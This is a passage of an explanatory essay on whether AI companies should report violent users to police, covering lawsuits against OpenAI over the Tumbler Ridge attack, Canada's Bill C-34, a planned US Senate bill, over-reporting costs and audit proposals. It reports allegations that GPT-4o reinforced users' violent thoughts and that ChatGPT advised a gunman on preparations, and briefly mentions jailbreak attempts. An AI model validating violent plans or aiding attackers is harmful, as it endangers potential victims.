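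British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). In September she asked for changes to the Criminal Code that would hold AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences and C-34 together would be enough. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs* (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses on 19 November. The bill still had to pass further stages in both houses.

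### What the lawsuits ask courts to decide

By September, OpenAI faced more than 50 lawsuits over harm to users or the people around them, according to Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (2026). Of these, 37 concern victims of the Tumbler Ridge attack, all in federal court in California. WTOP News' *Families of Canada school shooting victims sue OpenAI* (2026) reports that the families' claims include wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

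In *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the Korean lawyer 정 (2026) separates two theories in these suits. On the negligence theory, OpenAI detected a danger but did not tell the police, and so lost the chance to prevent the attack. The court must decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims, whether its reporting threshold met the legal standard of care, and whether a report would have made a difference. 정 points out that OpenAI can't escape a legal duty merely by showing that the case fell below a threshold it wrote itself.

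Under the product theory, the model GPT-4o was defective because its design led it to accept and reinforce users' violent thoughts. This claim could succeed even if the court finds that OpenAI had no duty to call the police. OpenAI denies the further allegation that a particular senior executive controlled the decision not to refer the account.

British Columbia filed its own suit in California on 21 September, together with the local school district. Tom's Hardware reports eight counts, including negligence, and an accusation that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. The plaintiffs want OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school, plus punitive damages. They also ask the court to order safety changes to ChatGPT and the release of the attacker's chats. Sharma said the company had refused to give the chats to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge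 shooter’s chat history*). The court may first have to decide whether California is the right place for the case.

The suits that eight US states filed on 14 October focus much less on reporting to the police. Iowa, Kansas, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in its own courts. According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the suits concern whether OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the chatbot, especially for young users. They also want the courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

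OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). On 4 December, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) still described the states' claims as allegations.

Florida filed a civil suit against OpenAI on 1 June, claiming product liability, negligence and unfair trade practices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Since April, the state has also been conducting a criminal investigation related to the Florida State University shooting. The state's attorney general says that ChatGPT advised the gunman on his preparations, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is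 'Hurting Kids'* reports that OpenAI denies that its products are connected to the allegations.

Prosecutors can investigate a company without charging it. If they charged OpenAI, a court would have to decide whether a company can commit a crime through its chatbot's answers, and whether anyone there had the state of mind the crime requires. The failure to report the user would be a separate question.

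### The bill Senator Hassan has promised

Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the GAO tests, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027. She told NHPR's *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026) that she wants a law barring companies from releasing a model until they clearly have safeguards against this kind of misuse. She also wants to hold companies to a high standard for reporting "bad actors who attempt to manipulate their models" to the police. Her committee plans early hearings, and she expects Congress to combine several committees' work into one package.

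The bill's effect will depend largely on how it defines a bad actor. People try to manipulate chatbots out of curiosity, for research or because a filter has blocked a harmless question. If an attempted jailbreak were enough to require a report, the police would receive reports about many people with no violent purpose, while someone who described a planned murder in plain words might not meet the definition. A rule based on evidence of danger to others would avoid both problems.

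Hassan's proposal to control the release of models would also not make a company report a threat it detects. The reporting rule is the part of her plan that is relevant to Tumbler Ridge.

### The costs of reporting too much

A mistaken referral can send police to the home of someone who is innocent or unwell. The best evidence comes from reports of child sexual abuse. In 2022, The New York Times reported that Google's software had flagged photographs a father took of his young son for a doctor. The San Francisco police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore his account. Figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties suggest that unhelpful reports are common. Irish police received 4,192 reports through the American clearing house in 2020 and confirmed about a fifth of them as child abuse material. Not all the others were mistakes, but each took up police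 time.

OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for violence. A threat is usually harder to judge than an image, so the error rate could be higher, though people also review these cases more closely. The danger of a police visit is also hard to measure. According to The Washington Post's records, roughly one in five people American police have shot dead since 2015 had a known mental illness. That is a reason to send trained mental health staff where possible, but it doesn't show how dangerous an average visit is.

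Requiring AI companies to warn the police may also stop people from asking for help. In *Doing Their Duty*, Edwards (2014) compared American states that adopted laws like the Tarasoff rule at different times. He estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. Dangerous patients may have avoided therapy or hidden their thoughts, and therapists may have avoided treating them. The estimate is uncertain because homicide rates change for many reasons that a comparison between states can miss.

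The evidence on duties to warn also concerns therapists, so it may not apply to chatbots. A chatbot may give poor support, and someone who stops confiding in it might talk to a friend or doctor instead. They might also tell no one, or move to an open-weight model. These possibilities have been argued but not measured. In August 2025, OpenAI cited privacy as its reason for not referring users to the police over self-harm alone, which at least exempts one large group of distressed people from referral.

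People might also avoid lawful subjects because they feel watched. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell suddenly, by a fifth or more, after the 2013 revelations about American government surveillance. Reading those articles was legal, and some readers had presumably wanted to understand the news. The effect could be larger for chatbots, because people reveal far more to them than to an encyclopedia, although many users already know that companies can read their chats.

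Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill may affect. A law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears that platforms would suppress lawful speech to avoid fines, according to Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says*. A company that could be fined for not reporting users to the police would have a similar reason to report too many people.

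The most serious harm from a duty to report threats may come from governments that treat criticism as violence. In 2005, a Chinese court sentenced the journalist Shi Tao to ten years in prison after Yahoo supplied information about his email account. Yahoo was responding to an official demand, whereas a company with a duty to report would contact the police without being asked. But if many countries copied the duty, some would define a threat to include organising a protest. This argument still relies on older cases that didn't involve chatbots. Legislators could reduce the danger by limiting the duty to attacks on people's lives and letting companies refuse to report to governments with a record of abuse.

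### Why looking for threats can increase liability

If the duty to warn depends on what a company knows, a company can avoid the duty by not monitoring its users. Suppose two companies run similar chatbots, and each has a user who goes on to commit an attack. The first spends $20 million a year on monitoring. Its reviewers read the user's chats but wrongly decide not to refer him to the police, and a court orders the company to pay $100 million. The second has no monitoring, so it knows nothing about its user and pays nothing. The first company has lost $120 million, even if its referrals prevented other attacks, because nobody pays it for preventing them.

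The Korean column calls it a paradox that a company that monitors its users' chats may bear more responsibility than one that doesn't. Online forums had a similar problem in the 1990s. In 1991, a federal court in New York declined to hold CompuServe responsible for a defamatory publication that it hadn't reviewed. In 1995, a state court there treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that moderate what other people post. Lawyers disagree about whether section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes.

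Existing reporting laws don't remove the incentive. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse when they learn of it, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. C-34 also appears not to require companies to search proactively for harmful content, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*. Requiring searches carries a constitutional risk in the United States. If the government orders a company to search private messages, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant.

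A company that chooses not to monitor chats could still be liable. The Tarasoff duty covers dangers that a therapist should have recognised, and a court might apply similar reasoning to a company that deliberately ignored an obvious risk. A claim that the chatbot itself is defective doesn't depend on whether anyone at the company read the chats.

One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it follows certain procedures. The Stored Communications Act already shields providers from suits over disclosures that it authorises. But if the law protects only companies that report, their only legal risk comes from not reporting, so a cautious lawyer will recommend referring almost everyone. A better safe harbour would also cover a careful decision not to report. Victims could reasonably object that this would take away their compensation when the decision turned out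 to be wrong. The law could still let them sue a company that ignored its own reviewers or failed to follow its procedures. GALA notes that C-34 would let companies defend themselves against the bill's own penalties by showing due diligence, which is close to this arrangement.

A second proposal is to send reports to an independent body instead of directly to the police. Its staff could include mental health specialists, and it could compare reports from several companies about the same person. Someone who was unwell but not dangerous might then get a call from a nurse. The body could also refuse to pass reports to an abusive government. But the extra step would add delay when hours may matter, so urgent cases would need a direct route to the police. The body would also hold a large collection of private conversations, and it could become as overloaded as the system for child abuse reports.

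The third remedy is to have outsiders audit the threshold for referral. An auditor could take 200 cases that a company had reviewed but not referred, remove the names and give them to an independent panel. If the panel would have referred only two, the company's threshold is probably close to what outside experts consider reasonable, but if it would have referred 80, the company would need to explain the difference. The panel could also measure whether the company's reviewers were consistent and how long they took, though it couldn't tell who would have attacked someone.

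An audit works only if the company keeps its records. The Korean column recommends setting out in advance who decides and on what criteria, and storing the reasons in a form that nobody can alter later. An auditor could then count how often leaders had overruled a reviewer who wanted to call the police.
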